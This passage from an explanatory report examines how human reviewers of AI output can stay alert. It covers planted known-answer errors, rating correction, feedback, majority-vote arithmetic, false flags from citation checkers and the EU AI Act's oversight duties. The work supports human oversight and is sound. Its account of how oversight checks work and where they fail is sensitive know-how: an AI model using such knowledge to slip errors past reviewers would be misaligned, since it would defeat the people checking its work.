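Somebody may use a document that still contains a planted false date, whereas a false gun exists only on the X-ray screener's display. The company's software therefore has to keep the correct version of the document and restore it after the review, whether or not the reviewer caught the error. Planted errors may also influence the reviewer. When experts in *EduPanel* revised their own ratings after seeing a planted error, 17% of the revisions went in the wrong direction.

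### Correcting for missed errors

Known-answer items allow another remedy, which is to correct reviewers' judgments afterwards. Some of Epping's participants gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. In one set of their averaged ratings, roughly 75% of the images rated between 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous, so a cutoff at 50% would have missed them. The researchers adjusted the ratings with this formula:

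ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

Here, *p* is the original rating and *f* is the corrected one. The images with known answers determine *α* and *β*. If *α* and *β* are both 1, for example, a rating of 35% becomes about 59%.

Misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, when researchers corrected each person's ratings, averaged nine of the corrected ratings and then corrected the average. Without the final correction, most of the cancerous cells went undetected. A company could do the same with contract summaries, but it could rarely afford nine reviews of each.

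### Experiencing failures and getting feedback

Training can let reviewers experience a system's failures instead of only mentioning them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some learned only that the aid could fail, while others also encountered failures during training. The second group later looked up more of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, but still not all of it. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether this kept them from following wrong advice.

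Feedback on real decisions can also correct misplaced trust. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to follow the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, with no reliable difference between them. This supports the interpretation that feedback contributed to the extra overrides in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

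Trust in the adviser started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. A reliable system rarely makes errors, so reviewers who get feedback on its real output may learn only to relax. Planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them avoids this problem.

Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback alone. This does not contradict Jones's result, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer about physics usually cannot see that it was wrong until somebody tells them, whereas a student who finds a T can see that it is one.

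Rewards may also help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, and a conflict between them gives her a reason to be suspicious. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people decide before seeing the suggestion, and others made them wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs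 that reduced it most.

Answering a question before getting advice does not protect people who know little about the subject. All of Jones's participants answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers after talking to the adviser. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right, though each question had only two options. In the last of the four experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

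People who know the subject may have the opposite problem and keep their first judgment too often, as Berger's participants did. After seeing the AI's rating, the experts in *EduPanel* revised their own about as often when the AI was wrong (21% of ratings) as when it was right (17%).

Judging first also means that a reviewer would have to summarise the contract herself, which takes away much of the time that AI saves. She could instead do this for a few contracts a week. Earlier research on automation supports doing the task by hand now and then. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency.

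### Shorter shifts and second reviewers

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that people monitoring for a rare signal miss it more often the longer they watch. This is a reason to divide reviewing into short shifts, with other work in between. But the right shift length for reading AI summaries is unknown, and the other work should not compete with reviewing for attention, because divided attention encourages complacency. A company could plant errors to find out when its reviewers start missing more of them.

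Slowing people down within a shift seems to help little. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

Adding reviewers works only if each one is good enough. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, people missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous. If each person has a probability *p* of recognising such a cell, and they judge independently, the probability that at least two out of three recognise it is

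*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 48.9%, a majority vote of the three reviewers would detect the error about 48.4% of the time, slightly less often than a single reviewer. Checking the cell whenever any reviewer doubts it would work better, though it would raise more false alarms. The chance that all three miss it would be about 13% if their misses were independent, but in practice reviewers who see the same rare errors tend to miss the same ones.

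Experiments disagree about whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Planted errors may therefore add little if a company already has two reviewers.

How much people need to review also depends on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

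### When most flags are false

Software that flags doubtful answers gives reviewers fewer things to look at, but when errors are rare, most flags are false. Suppose an AI system supplies 1,000 references, 20 of which do not exist. A checking program flags 18 of those 20, but also 98 (10%) of the 980 real ones, so 84% of its flags are false. If a better model invents only two references in 1,000, about 98% of the same program's flags will be false.

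Real citation checkers give similar results. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references are invented, only one in every six to ten references flagged by the best checkers is actually invented. The most aggressive checkers detect at least 87% of invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct. A more cautious program, which the researchers developed alongside the test, was right about one flag in four.

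*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. About 16% of the flags from the program above are true, so a reviewer who behaved the same way would open about 16% of them. Unless she could guess which flags were true, she would find about three of the 18 invented references the program had caught.

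Yet flags can also counter the low-prevalence effect. About 16% of the flagged references are invented, compared with 2% overall, so a reviewer who checks every flag will find errors regularly. The company has to set the program's threshold so that she can keep up, and attaching the evidence to each flag helps her dismiss false ones quickly.

### What European law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make it possible for human overseers to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas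 such as law enforcement and border control.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include education and criminal proceedings. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

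In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act makes the company that provides an AI system responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the organisation that uses the system controls some causes of overreliance, including workload, training and working conditions. They warn that providers may treat giving notice as enough to meet the duty, and that awareness could make overseers reject too many correct outputs.

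There is little evidence that awareness alone keeps reviewers alert. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, although Bahner's experiment suggests that experiencing failures can increase checking. General disclaimers have not done much better in studies of chatbots. The participants who missed 51.1% of cancerous cells knew before each block how many of the cells would be cancerous. Knowing that cancerous cells were rare did not protect them and may have contributed to their misses, though nobody had told them about the low-prevalence effect itself.

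The duty will also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that to prove someone relied too much on a system, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. Planted errors would help, because whoever plants them knows the right answer.
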